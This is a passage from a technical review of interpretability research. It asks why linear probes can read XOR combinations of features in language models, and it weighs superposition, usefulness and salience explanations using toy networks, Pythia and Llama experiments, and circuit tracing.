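Fabien Roger directly tested whether XORs appear by accident. He was suspicious of the probes in Marks's experiments that scored far below 50%, so he made artificial data. Each input was a vector of +1s and −1s, and each feature was one entry. He passed these vectors through ten randomly initialised ReLU layers with skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer, and then trained probes.

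The probes did not find XORs when every entry was a separate feature, but they did when he built each input from many copies of a shorter vector. Roger commented that features in transformers are often redundant, but perhaps not enough for this effect.

Roger's negative result is consistent with the theorem on random weights, because the theorem assumes that few features are present on each input, whereas half of his were present on a typical input. Counting dimensions also predicts his result, because d independent features, if fully readable, already use up everything that linear readings of d dimensions can recover, which leaves nothing for the XORs.

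Copying the features leaves dimensions free for their XORs. If n distinct features are each copied k times, the vector has nk entries but only n features and about n²/2 pairs. For example, 100 features copied 51 times give 5,100 dimensions. The features need only 100 of these, which leaves 5,000 for the 4,950 XORs. For one layer with as many neurons as entries, the formula from the previous calculation gives an accuracy of Φ(1.32√(k/n)). With 100 features, this is about 55% for a single copy, 91% when there are as many copies as features, and 99.6% when there are four times as many. Redundancy on this scale matches Roger's description of the features as "very redundant".

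Whether accidental XORs appear therefore depends on how many features vary relative to the number of dimensions. Copying features and making them sparse both reduce the competition for dimensions. So does a narrow dataset, because features that never vary don't need dimensions of their own. Roger's experiment limits where accidental XORs can appear but does not rule them out in language models.

### Why did shuffling Llama remove the XOR?

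Marks's control is harder to reconcile with this account. When he shuffled Llama 2's weights, probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but they could no longer detect the XOR of the two more accurately than OR would allow. The shuffled model is a random network of the same size, with thousands of dimensions, tested on the same narrow dataset. By the reasoning above, by-product XORs should be likely under these conditions.

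Width and sparsity are unlikely explanations, because the shuffled model was as wide as the original and the text was just as uniform. Redundancy is more plausible. A trained model may spread a feature such as "contains *not*" over many directions and neurons because many later computations depend on it, while a shuffled model passes on little more than a scrambled copy of the word's vector.

Attention may matter even more. Marks read the activations at the final full stop, so information about both words had to reach that position through attention heads. Suppose that shuffled heads spread their attention evenly over ten tokens, while trained heads can focus on the relevant words. With shuffled heads, each word then contributes about a tenth as much at the full stop as it would with a fully focused head. In the formulas above, reducing both weights by a factor of ten makes p ten times shorter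 but r a hundred times shorter, because r depends on their product. A probe might still detect each word easily but fail to detect the XOR.

Limited data would make the problem worse. When a probe uses the difference between group means and has only 2,400 training examples in 5,120 dimensions, its direction contains considerable random error. For an XOR with |r| equal to the standard deviation s of the noise, this error lowers accuracy from 84% to about 71%, which is below the accuracy for OR. For |r| = 3s, it lowers accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. The shuffled model could therefore contain XORs that Marks's probes missed.

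Under these explanations, training could contribute to XORs without rewarding them. Training would bring the two features to the same position, strengthen them and write them redundantly, and the neurons they share would then produce the XOR.

But the account also assumes that features still share neurons after training, which is not guaranteed. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled half of the features and ignored the others. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. So whether features come to share neurons can depend on the training objective, even in a very small network.

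Shuffling only the neurons' weights in Llama 2, while keeping the trained attention layers, would help to separate these possibilities. Information about both words would still reach the full stop, at least in the first few layers. If the XOR remained readable, shared neurons with random weights would be enough to produce it. If the XOR disappeared while both words remained strongly represented, the neurons' trained weights would have to play a more specific role.

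## A small trained network that makes every pairwise combination readable

Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer can make every pairwise AND readable, but not that training would find such a layer. In *Compressed Computation*, the independent researcher Adam Newgas trained one and worked out how it works. The same neurons also make XORs readable, and he suggests that this explains Marks's results.

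### The task and the solution

The network has 100 yes-or-no inputs, usually with exactly three on at a time. They feed into a single ReLU layer, usually of 1,000 neurons, and a linear readout is trained to output the AND of every pair of inputs. There are 4,950 pairs, too many for each to have its own neuron. The readout is much larger than the ReLU layer, with about ten million weights.

When three inputs are present, only 3 pairs have both members present, 291 have one and 4,656 have neither. A network that always output zero would therefore be right about nearly every pair. To keep the network from learning to do this, Newgas weighted the errors so that the three cases counted equally. He also used weight decay, which penalises large weights.

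He varied the number of neurons from 20 to 10,000 and the number of inputs present. When few inputs were present, training found much the same solution at almost every width, though narrower layers had larger errors. Each neuron's 100 input weights took roughly two values, one positive and one negative, in no apparent pattern. The solution is dense, meaning that every neuron responds to every input and contributes to every output. Training did not assign a separate neuron to each pair, even when there were enough neurons to do so.

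Newgas attributes the dense solution to weight decay, which favours many small weights over a few large ones, and to averaging over more neurons, which reduces the error. He estimates that a dense layer therefore beats Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction when few inputs are present and the layer is wide. This estimate is little guide to his own network, because with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons the formula for the sparse construction would connect each input to about 67% of the neurons (using natural logarithms), too many to count as sparse.

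The solution began to fail when ten inputs were present, particularly in layers with no more neurons than inputs. For each pair, some networks then output roughly 0.4 times the number of its inputs that were present. A threshold at 0.6 still gives AND, but this output is purely additive and contains no XOR. Other networks kept their random starting weights in the first layer and relied entirely on the readout.

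### Four classes of neuron

Newgas gives 0.1 and −0.25 as representative weights, with about 75% of them positive. He adds a bias of 0.05 for illustration. For any two inputs f₁ and f₂, coded 1 for present and 0 for absent, the neurons fall into four classes:

- A has the weight 0.1 for both inputs.
- B1 has 0.1 for f₁ and −0.25 for f₂.
- B2 has −0.25 for f₁ and 0.1 for f₂.
- C has −0.25 for both inputs.

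If only f₂ is present, for example, a B1 neuron receives −0.25 + 0.05 = −0.2 and outputs 0. Ignoring the other 98 inputs, the outputs are:

| Present | A | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| only f₂ | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| only f₁ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let each letter now stand for the average output of its class. Three linear readouts then recover AND, XOR and the first input:

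- AND = 4(A + C − B1 − B2)
- XOR = (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C
- f₁ = 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C

| Present | AND | XOR | f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 4(0.10 − 0.10) = 0 | 0.667 − 0.667 = 0 | 0.2 + 0.133 − 0.2 − 0.133 = 0 |
| only f₂ | 4(0.15 − 0.15) = 0 | (20/3) × 0.15 = 1 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 |
| only f₁ | 4(0.15 − 0.15) = 0 | (20/3) × 0.15 = 1 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 |
| both | 4 × 0.25 = 1 | 0 | 4 × 0.25 = 1 |

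The formula for f₁ printed in the paper swaps the coefficients of B1 and B2. Applied to the paper's table, it gives 1 when only f₂ is present and 0 when only f₁ is present, so it reads out f₂ instead.

The four classes respond in linearly independent ways, so a suitable readout can produce any Boolean function of the two inputs.

Each other input that is present adds 0.1 or −0.25 to a neuron's input. The AND readout tolerates these errors because they cancel on average. When only f₁ is present, A and B1 neurons receive the same input from the pair, and so do B2 and C neurons, so the four averages cancel whichever other inputs are present. When f₁, f₂ and one other input are present, the average reading is 1.05 instead of 1. With the same weights and ten inputs present, it falls to 0.44, by a calculation that is not in the paper. The noise also grows, so it makes sense that the solution fails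 when many inputs are present.

### Why a probe would prefer the basic feature

Marks worried that a probe for f₁, trained only where f₂ is absent, could just as well learn f₁ XOR f₂. Newgas answers that the XOR needs larger weights, so a probe with a penalty on large weights tends to favour f₁.

The paper does not calculate how much larger the weights are, but its formulas make this possible. If each class is treated as a single unit, the vector of class coefficients has a length of about 6.8 for f₁ and 16.3 for XOR, a ratio of 2.4. But the classes differ in size. If 75% of the weights are positive, A contains about 56% of the neurons, B1 and B2 about 19% each, and C only 6%. The XOR readout puts its largest coefficient on C, where few neurons share it, so each needs a large weight. When neurons are counted individually, the XOR readout is about 3.5 times as long as the readout for f₁. A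 probe that can also add a constant to its output can use smaller weights for both, which reduces the ratio to about 2.6.

The paper notes that a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty) may reverse the preference for some shares of positive weights. With the numbers above, it does not, because the sum is 13.3 for f₁ and 26.7 for XOR regardless of the share. A penalty on the squared weights does favour XOR, but only if fewer than about 14.5% of the weights are positive.

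In the same table, the main-effect vector of f₁ is about 2.9 times as long as the interaction vector, so f₁ produces about eight times as much variance as the XOR when all four input combinations are equally common. More than half of the neurons belong to class A, which adds the two inputs and contributes nothing to the interaction. The network therefore reproduces the pattern in the salience account without any feature being marked as basic.

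Newgas predicts that probes will transfer for this reason. However, his argument compares readouts that are correct for all four combinations, whereas Marks's probe only has to be correct where f₂ is absent. The smallest weights that achieve this are proportional to 2 for neurons in A and B1 and to −1 for neurons in B2 and C. Where f₂ is present, adding f₁ still raises the score 87% as much as it did in training, so the XOR does little harm. But f₂ also raises the score, and inputs with only f₂ land almost exactly on the old threshold. With any noise, the probe would misclassify nearly half of them unless the researcher reset the threshold. In this example, the overlap between the two basic features harms transfer more than their XOR does.

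### How far the result carries

Newgas also froze the first layer at random weights and trained only the readout. The readout weights followed a similar pattern, and the error was larger only by a constant factor. The two-valued weights therefore help but are not essential, which agrees with Hänni and colleagues' results on random weights.

The readout was trained to compute AND for every pair of features, so the network had a use for every combination. The question in Llama 2 is whether a combination becomes readable when the network has no use for it. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, his post on the same experiment, Newgas suggests that it would. He expects a network that had to compute ANDs within two separate groups of features to use all its neurons for both groups, because this averages out more error. A probe could then also read combinations of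 features from different groups. He had not tested this, and he knew of only indirect evidence for such a circuit in a real language model.

A further difference is that each of Newgas's inputs has its own coordinate, whereas a language model's features probably reach a layer in superposition. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate how many dimensions are needed to read ANDs directly from such a vector. They give m features random directions, with k of them present on each input. For each pair, a threshold unit adds the readings of the two features and checks whether the sum exceeds a common threshold. With the best threshold, all the answers are likely to be correct once the number of dimensions exceeds about

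k(3√(2 log k) + √(2 log(m − k)))²

For 100,000 features with 30 present, the formula gives about 4,800 dimensions, slightly fewer than Llama 2 13B has. This is a rough estimate because the formula is exact only in the limit of many features. It suggests that a model of that size could have separable ANDs for every pair without any neurons computing them, but XOR still needs an interaction vector.

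### The dispute over compressed computation

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the term "compressed computation" for networks that perform more computations than they have neurons. Its example has 50 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero. For each input x, the network must output x + ReLU(x), and a residual connection supplies the x. The trained network had a lower error than the obvious solution, which computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to be sharing its neurons among the computations. The paper suggests, however, that this might differ subtly from computation in superposition.

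Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The network stores the inputs along random directions that overlap slightly, so the residual connection leaks a little of each input into the outputs for the others. The neurons have to correct this leakage as well as compute the ReLUs. In effect, their target is

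ReLU(x) + Mx

where x is now the list of all inputs and the matrix M describes the mixing. When the team set M to zero, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. A network that had trained with mixing also lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it. Up to a point, more mixing meant a lower error. This is good evidence that the network was exploiting the mixing, although Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars, and the team did not fully explain the trained weights.

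The criticism does not apply to Newgas's network, despite the shared name. His network has no residual connection, and its targets are exact ANDs, so there is no mixing to exploit.

The ReLU task can still produce shared neurons if training minimises the fourth power of the error, as the previous section described. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, also tested whether each feature's small group of neurons identifies it. When they placed the activations that one feature produced on another feature's neurons, the largest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. Replacing the weights with only three numbers and a list of each feature's neurons raised the error by 13%, while ignoring half of the features would have made it about 28 times as large.

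This network shows that shared neurons do not always produce strong XORs. The input weights from a feature are about 0.34 to its own neurons and −0.02 to the others, and there are no biases. If two features share a neuron and both have the value 1, the neuron receives 0.68 and outputs 0.68, exactly the sum of its outputs for each feature alone. It therefore contributes nothing to the interaction vector. The remaining neurons contribute only slightly, through the small negative weights. With no other inputs active, the main-effect vector is more than 20 times as long as the interaction vector, compared with 2.9 times in Newgas's example. This ratio is again calculated from the published weights, not measured, but it suggests that the strength of by-product XORs depends heavily on what the network has learned to compute.

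*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* describes the same kind of sparse code in another small network, a ReLU network that learned to output probability distributions concentrated on a few tokens. Each token had a small set of neurons, and the network computed its output from the union of the active sets. This resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores a set of items compactly but occasionally gives false positives.

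Training can also avoid shared codes altogether. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* reports on a network with six neurons that had to recognise the names of eight athletes from their first and last names. Some neurons computed a shared AND, responding when both names of any one of several athletes were present. Others worked in pairs that gave each first name a score and the matching last name the opposite score, so the total x was zero for a correct pair. One neuron computed ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x), and any output from either counted against the name. For a single first name with score 1 and its last name with score −1, the sum of the two outputs is the XOR of the two names. The network uses this XOR to reject wrong combinations, so it is not a by-product.

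## The usefulness account: combinations are computed because later layers need them

Language models also have a reason to recognise names. "Michael Jordan" calls for different continuations from "Michael Smith" or "Keith Jordan", so a model predicts text better if it computes the conjunction of the two names. On the usefulness account, training rewards a network for computing combinations because later layers use them. It comes in three versions:

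- The network learns specific conjunctions, such as "Michael Jordan", because each one helps to predict text.
- It learns many other useful features that happen to correlate with a combination, and a probe pools their signals.
- Its early layers compute many combinations speculatively, before the network has the information to tell which ones matter.

The hard case for all three is the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*", which has no evident use.

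### From one AND to an XOR

Let f₁ be 1 if the first name is Michael, let f₂ be 1 if the last name is Jordan, and suppose the network writes f₁ AND f₂ along a direction of its own. A probe can then compute

f₁ + f₂ − α(f₁ AND f₂)

| Name | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Smith | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Keith Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

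When α is greater than 1, the two names with a single match score highest, so a threshold just below 1 gives the XOR even though the network never had to compute it.

The resulting XOR is weak even if the network represents the conjunction as strongly as it represents each name. Suppose "Michael", "Jordan" and the conjunction each have a vector of length L, at right angles to one another. The conjunction is present in one of the four combinations, so the interaction vector r is a quarter of the conjunction's vector and has length L/4. The main-effect vector p of "Michael" is half of the vector for "Michael" plus a quarter of the conjunction's, so its length is about 0.56L. If the four combinations are equally common, the first name therefore produces five times as much variance as the XOR. A longer vector for the conjunction reduces this ratio, but the first name always produces more variance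 than the XOR.

Transfer should also be asymmetric in this case. A probe for "Michael" trained only on people who are not called Jordan learns the vector for "Michael" alone, because the conjunction never occurs in its training data, so it works just as well on Jordans. A probe trained only on Jordans relies equally on "Michael" and on the conjunction. For any other Michael, half of that signal is missing, and the score falls exactly on the threshold. If the XOR of "Alice" and "not" comes from a single AND, a probe for "Alice" should transfer better from plain statements to negated ones than the other way round. Marks did not report that comparison.

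### Compound words

The best early evidence that language models compute conjunctions because they are useful comes from compound words such as "social security", which a model receives as two tokens. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied 21 of these compounds in Pythia, a family of open models, and looked for neurons that respond to the compound but not to either word when it is paired with a different one.

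Many neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The model can still identify the compound by combining several neurons that otherwise respond to different phrases. For "social security", the sum of three neurons in one layer separated the compound almost perfectly from all other token combinations in the data. Sharing neurons works well for two-word phrases because only one can end at any given token, so the phrases that share a neuron don't occur at the same token.

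The weights suggest that this is not an accident. In the first quarter of the MLP layers, neurons tend to have large input weights and large negative biases. A negative bias keeps a neuron inactive until several inputs are active together, as in f₁ + f₂ − 1. This evidence is indirect, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that probing reveals little about causes. The same biases would also make a neuron respond to combinations that aren't useful to the model.

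### Looking up an athlete's sport

A team at Google DeepMind studied a more demanding case in *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts. Pythia 2.8B can name the sport of many athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. For two-token names, the team reduced the lookup to five MLP layers, which receive the sum of a vector for the first name and one for the last name. This reduced model named the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

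Recalling an athlete's sport from their name can involve an XOR. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but a model has no basis for linking the invented names "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" to the sport. If each full name is represented by the sum of its first-name and surname vectors, the two real names have the same total as the two invented ones. A neuron that reads these sums directly and responds to both players must therefore also respond to at least one invented name. To avoid this, an earlier layer has to add an interaction vector, which depends on the combination of first name and surname.

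The team in effect measured the length of r. They took the midpoint between a layer's outputs for the two real names, and the midpoint for the two names with the surnames swapped. These midpoints are 2|r| apart. The team divided this distance by the one they got when they replaced the swapped names with arbitrary unknown ones. A ratio of 0 means no interaction, and a ratio of 1 means the swapped names are no closer to the originals than arbitrary names are.

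| What the team measured | Interaction, relative to arbitrary names |
|---|---|
| outputs of the trained MLP layers | mostly 60–70% |
| outputs of the same layers with shuffled weights | 20–40% |
| residual stream after layer 2 | about 30% |
| residual stream after layer 6 | about 50% |

This resembles Marks's control with shuffled weights, except that the team shuffled only the MLP layers and measured distances instead of probe accuracy. Random weights were enough to produce a considerable interaction, and training roughly doubled it. The increase fits Marks's finding that training contributes to XORs, and the interaction under random weights suggests that his shuffled model may have contained XORs too faint for his probes to detect.

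Repeating the measurement with names the model did not know made no significant difference. So the layers combine first and last names even when there is no fact to look up, which is hard to explain if the model learns each conjunction separately because it is useful. Some knowledge of specific names does enter in the early layers, since known names produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones.

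The team traced where the conjunctions arise using a quantity they call non-linear excess, which for a single neuron is four times the neuron's entry in r. They computed it for each athlete from about 10,000 combinations of first and last names, only one of which was the athlete's own. For the median athlete, the neurons that write directly to the part of the model that extracts the sport computed only about 23% of the conjunction signal themselves. Most of the rest came from earlier neurons. The team cautioned against relying too heavily on this figure, because it depends on several subjective choices about which neurons to count.

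One neuron in layer 5 responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. When the team fixed the neuron's output at its average, the model's loss (its prediction error) on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. Later layers therefore use the result of the lookup, but the experiment doesn't identify which conjunctions produce that result. The team considered its attempt to reverse-engineer the lookup mostly a failure.

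In *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) build MLPs that store a given list of facts, instead of probing trained models. According to Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), such constructions explain how language models can store facts at the highest rate that information theory allows. These constructions show that neurons can store facts efficiently, but a trained model may do it differently.

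### Conjunctions in circuit tracing

Since 2025, researchers have traced conjunctions through larger models. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replace a model's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder. This network approximates the MLP outputs using many artificial units, few of which are active at once. Each unit adds up its inputs and becomes active only if the sum exceeds a threshold. It computes a conjunction if two inputs together exceed the threshold but neither does alone.

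*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses 30 million such units to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". Units for Dallas activate units for Texas, which combine with units for "capital" to activate units that promote "Austin".

The team then tested this account in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas units made the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the units that promote capitals made it output something other than a capital. When the team replaced the Texas units with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

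These experiments show that the answer depends on both inputs, but not that the model computes an AND. If "Texas" promoted all Texan words and "capital" promoted all capitals, "Austin" would have the highest total without any AND. Measuring the non-linear excess of the Austin units would distinguish an AND from a plain sum, for which the excess is zero.

Addition is a clearer case. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also describes a unit that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Separate contributions from the two digits can't replace units like this. Even when each digit is either 0 or 5, finding the last digit of the sum requires an XOR, because 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 end in 0, while 0 + 5 and 5 + 0 end in 5.

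However, the examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In an 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder reproduced the model's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. A transcoder might also form conjunctions that the original model lacks. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder units are "neurons in disguise". When a unit matches a real neuron, the original model computes that conjunction too.

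Together, these results are good evidence that language models compute some conjunctions because they are useful. They don't explain Marks's stranger examples, such as the XOR of "true" and "banana", although a model might benefit from keeping track of what Alice denies. A clearly useful XOR can also look very different from these examples. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), a small transformer learned a rule that requires XOR, and one of its neurons had a mean activation of 1.00 when the XOR was true and 0.00 when it was false.

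### Pooling many useful features

Marks prefers an explanation that could hold even if the model had no use for the combination itself. Llama 2 might have features such as, hypothetically, "a woman is contradicting someone" or "this line of dialogue is a refusal". Such features could be more common when "Alice" and "not" occur together than expected from each word's separate effect, so a probe could add them up to detect the combination.

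The number of features this takes depends on how noisy they are. Suppose K features each shift by +δ or −δ depending on the XOR, with independent noise of standard deviation s. A probe that sums them has an accuracy of Φ(√K δ/s). To reach 99.87%, it needs 900 features if δ is 0.1s, 100 if δ is 0.3s, and nine if δ equals s. Marks thought it would be surprising if a random pair of words had either hundreds of weakly related features or a few with so little noise.

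The control with shuffled weights is compatible with pooling, but it doesn't favour pooling over other explanations that depend on training.

Researchers could test the pooling explanation by tracing which parts of the model contribute to the probe's score. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) proposes a circuit-tracing framework for linear probes that could be used for this. If pooling is right, the score for "Alice" XOR "not" should come largely from features recognisably related to the combination, such as refusals. If shared neurons are responsible, most contributions should have no recognisable relation to it.

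*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) gives a rough indication of how much combinations contribute overall. Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 features on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the autoencoder's errors from those features. Products of two features supplied 4.5% of the correction, and single features the rest. The small share fits the view that combinations are faint, although the second network may have missed many of them.

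Claflin also varied one unit of the second network and measured the effect on words that differed in formality and emotion. The effects of formality and emotion were not additive (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence that the model uses such interactions, because he had picked the unit out of 7,500 for its sensitivity to these two properties.

### Computing combinations in advance

Marks also imagined a transformer whose first six layers compute the XOR of every pair of features they have, while later layers compute new features only when there is a reason to. Later layers could then use any Boolean function of the early features, as Shah had suggested. Such a model would explain the XOR of "Alice" and "not", but it might not explain the XOR of "Alice" and truth, since a model may need several layers to work out whether a statement is true. Marks mentioned a variant in which the model combines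 only features that pass through the same attention head.

Gwern, a commenter on the post, found the idea less strange than Marks did and compared it to reservoir computing, in which a fixed and often random network turns an input into many complicated signals and training adjusts only a readout that selects the useful ones. He argued that early transformer layers are in a similar position because they have mostly local information and no summary of the task from previous steps. In a standard language model, a word's vector also can't depend on a question that comes later, so the vector may already need to contain a combination that the question requires.

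Training could reward this strategy even if most combinations never proved useful. A layer that combines features indiscriminately would still produce the few combinations that later layers use, and the rest would require few extra neurons because combinations can share them. Marks similarly suggested to Shah that the model may have learned to compute many XORs in general instead of learning particular ones.

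Google DeepMind's team had tested a related hypothesis they called "hash and lookup", in which early layers give every pair of names its own nearly random representation, whether or not the model knows the person, and later layers look up the facts. The strong interactions between unknown names fit this well. But if the pure version were true, a probe would have read the sport no better than chance until the lookup began, and its accuracy instead rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The team thought a partial version might be true but found it extremely hard to falsify. They also noted that an MLP layer may represent the intersection of two features even if the model never uses it.

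Gwern drew several predictions from his argument. Useless XORs should disappear as a model approaches perfect prediction. They should also shrink under sparse training, which penalises unnecessary activity or connections, and under distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Removing them should make the model worse at learning new tasks, either through further training or from examples in a prompt. Recurrent networks, which carry a summary forward from one step to the next, should compute fewer of them.

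Not all of these predictions separate speculation from a mere by-product of shared neurons.

| Test | If XORs are speculative | If XORs are a by-product |
|---|---|---|
| sparse training | they shrink | they probably shrink too, because features share fewer neurons |
| distillation into a smaller model | they shrink | they become harder to read, because fewer neurons carry them |
| depth | mostly early layers produce them | any layer where features share neurons can produce them |
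| removal | the model learns less from its prompt | little changes |

Distillation would be more informative if the new model were as wide as the original. To study depth, a researcher would have to measure how much each layer adds to r, because an XOR computed in an early layer stays in the residual stream and can still be decoded many layers later.

No published experiment seems to have run any of these tests on XORs in a language model. The interactions between names in Pythia were strong throughout layers 2 to 6, but these are early layers, so the measurements don't show whether later layers stop producing them. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) examined XOR at six layers of two smaller Pythia models. At each layer, a probe had to multiply the readings of the two features to get their XOR. But those readings were the probe's only inputs, so it could not have detected a separate direction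 for the XOR.

Oskin (2026) came closest to a removal experiment in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*. He trained small 12-layer language models and forced every layer to keep its activations close to the directions from which the model reads off its next word. This cut the effective number of dimensions in the earlier layers from about 25 to 14, but performance on ordinary text and two language benchmarks stayed the same, so the models evidently did not need all of those dimensions for these tests.

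It is unclear whether the lost dimensions held any speculative combinations. Oskin's measure gives little weight to faint directions. For example, 25 equally strong features have 300 pairs. If each pair's XOR has a hundredth of a feature's variance, adding all 300 XORs raises the effective number of dimensions only from 25 to 31. The benchmarks also don't require a model to learn an arbitrary new rule from its prompt, the task where speculative combinations should help most.

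A more direct test would use examples to teach the model such a rule, for instance answering "yes" when exactly one of "Alice" and "not" is present. The researcher would then remove the interaction vector at the example statements and, as a control, remove an equally large component along a random direction. If the model had computed the XOR in case it was needed, removing the vector should impair the new task much more than the control does but barely change predictions on ordinary text.

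## Do simple features take up more variance? Controlled training and brain recordings

The tagging, superposition and usefulness accounts all allow basic features to be more salient than XORs, but for different reasons. If a feature's strength reflects how useful it is to the network, a single feature and an XOR that are equally useful should be represented about equally strongly. If single features are stronger by default, the single feature should still be represented more strongly. This is hard to check in a language model, because nobody knows how useful each feature is to the model. It is easier in small networks trained on artificial tasks, where the researcher decides what role each feature plays.

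### An easy feature and a hard one

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen gave a five-layer network 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs carried an easy feature, which a linear classifier could read, and the other half carried a hard feature that required an XOR. The network had to predict a label that matched the hard feature on 90% of examples. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy feature matched the label, from 50% to 100% of examples. At 80%, the trained network already relied more on the easy feature, even though the hard feature matched the label more often.

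In that experiment, both features could be used to predict the same label, so the easy one may have been stronger only because the network used it more. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) avoided this problem by giving each feature its own output. The easy feature was the value of one of 32 inputs. The hard feature was the XOR of four other inputs, which is true when an odd number of them are 1. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. After training, a four-layer network predicted both features perfectly on new data.

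Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. In *Representation biases*, they report over 50% for the easy feature and only around 5% for the hard one. If each feature is present half the time, the easy feature's main-effect vector is therefore at least three times as long as the hard feature's.

This lead grew during training and was not simply left over from the input. In an untrained layer, each of the 32 inputs would explain at most about 3% of the variance on average. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, but the variance along that feature's direction kept growing long afterwards, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was rising fastest.

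The hard feature took up less variance but was no less important to the output. When the team moved the activations far enough along either feature's direction, the network changed its answer for that feature on every test input and kept its answers for the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift. An analysis of only the top two principal components would still have missed it. The network identified the easy feature perfectly from those two components, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until the team kept at least four. Training on more easy features pushed the hard one into even later components. Marks's plots also showed the XOR of "Alice" and "not" only in later components.

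These results count against the idea that usefulness alone determines a feature's strength, and against the simplest version of tagging, in which the network strengthens a combination once it needs that combination as a feature in its own right. But the comparison with Llama 2 is indirect, because the hard feature combined four inputs instead of two, and the easy feature was not one of those four.

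### Do probes prefer the stronger feature?

The salience account also assumes that a probe will rely mainly on the stronger of two features that fit its labels equally well. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training new classifiers on their networks' activations, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally often. They then tested the classifiers on data where only one of the features still predicted the label.

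When both features were weak predictors, the classifiers relied on them equally. As both became more reliable, the classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. Marks's transfer problem is the extreme case, because a feature and its XOR with b both fit the labels perfectly as long as b never changes. A classifier trained on that problem should therefore rely much more on the more salient of the two.

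### Learning order and the many ways to build an XOR

Lampinen and colleagues changed the order of training to find out what causes the gap. Learning the easy feature first made little difference, since the network learns it first anyway. Learning the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still took up more variance, so learning order is only part of the explanation.

A network can also compute XOR in several ways. It could use one neuron for "X or Y" and one for "not both", and require both neurons to be active. Or it could use one neuron for "only X" and one for "only Y", and require either to be active.

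| Inputs | "X or Y" | "not both" | "only X" | "only Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| only X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| only Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first pair of neurons responds identically to "only X" and "only Y", and the second pair responds identically to "neither" and "both", so no transformation can recover either code from the other. In both codes, X, Y and their XOR each explain a third of the variance (a calculation that is not in the paper), even though the neurons serve only to compute the XOR. A single input needs no intermediate steps, so it explains all the variance devoted to it.

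To allow for this, the team measured the variance explained by all 16 patterns of the four inputs instead of by their XOR alone. The gap remained large when the network learned both features together. When it learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature's inputs explained slightly more variance. Learning order and intermediate steps together account for the difference in these networks, and neither requires a record of which features are basic.

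Features present in only 10% of examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier because those features receive more updates. But part of the difference follows directly from the factor 4f(1 − f) in the salience account. This factor is 0.36 when f = 0.1, so a rare feature has almost two-thirds less variance than one present in half of examples, even if its main-effect vector is just as long.

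### Where the pattern weakens or reverses

Deeper networks had a larger gap between easy and hard features, while width made little difference. The gap usually remained when the team changed the training algorithm. However, when they trained networks to convergence using the common algorithm Adam with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, the hard feature had a slight lead. The easy feature still dominated earlier in those runs. Lampinen and colleagues expect large models to resemble these earlier stages, because developers rarely train them to convergence.

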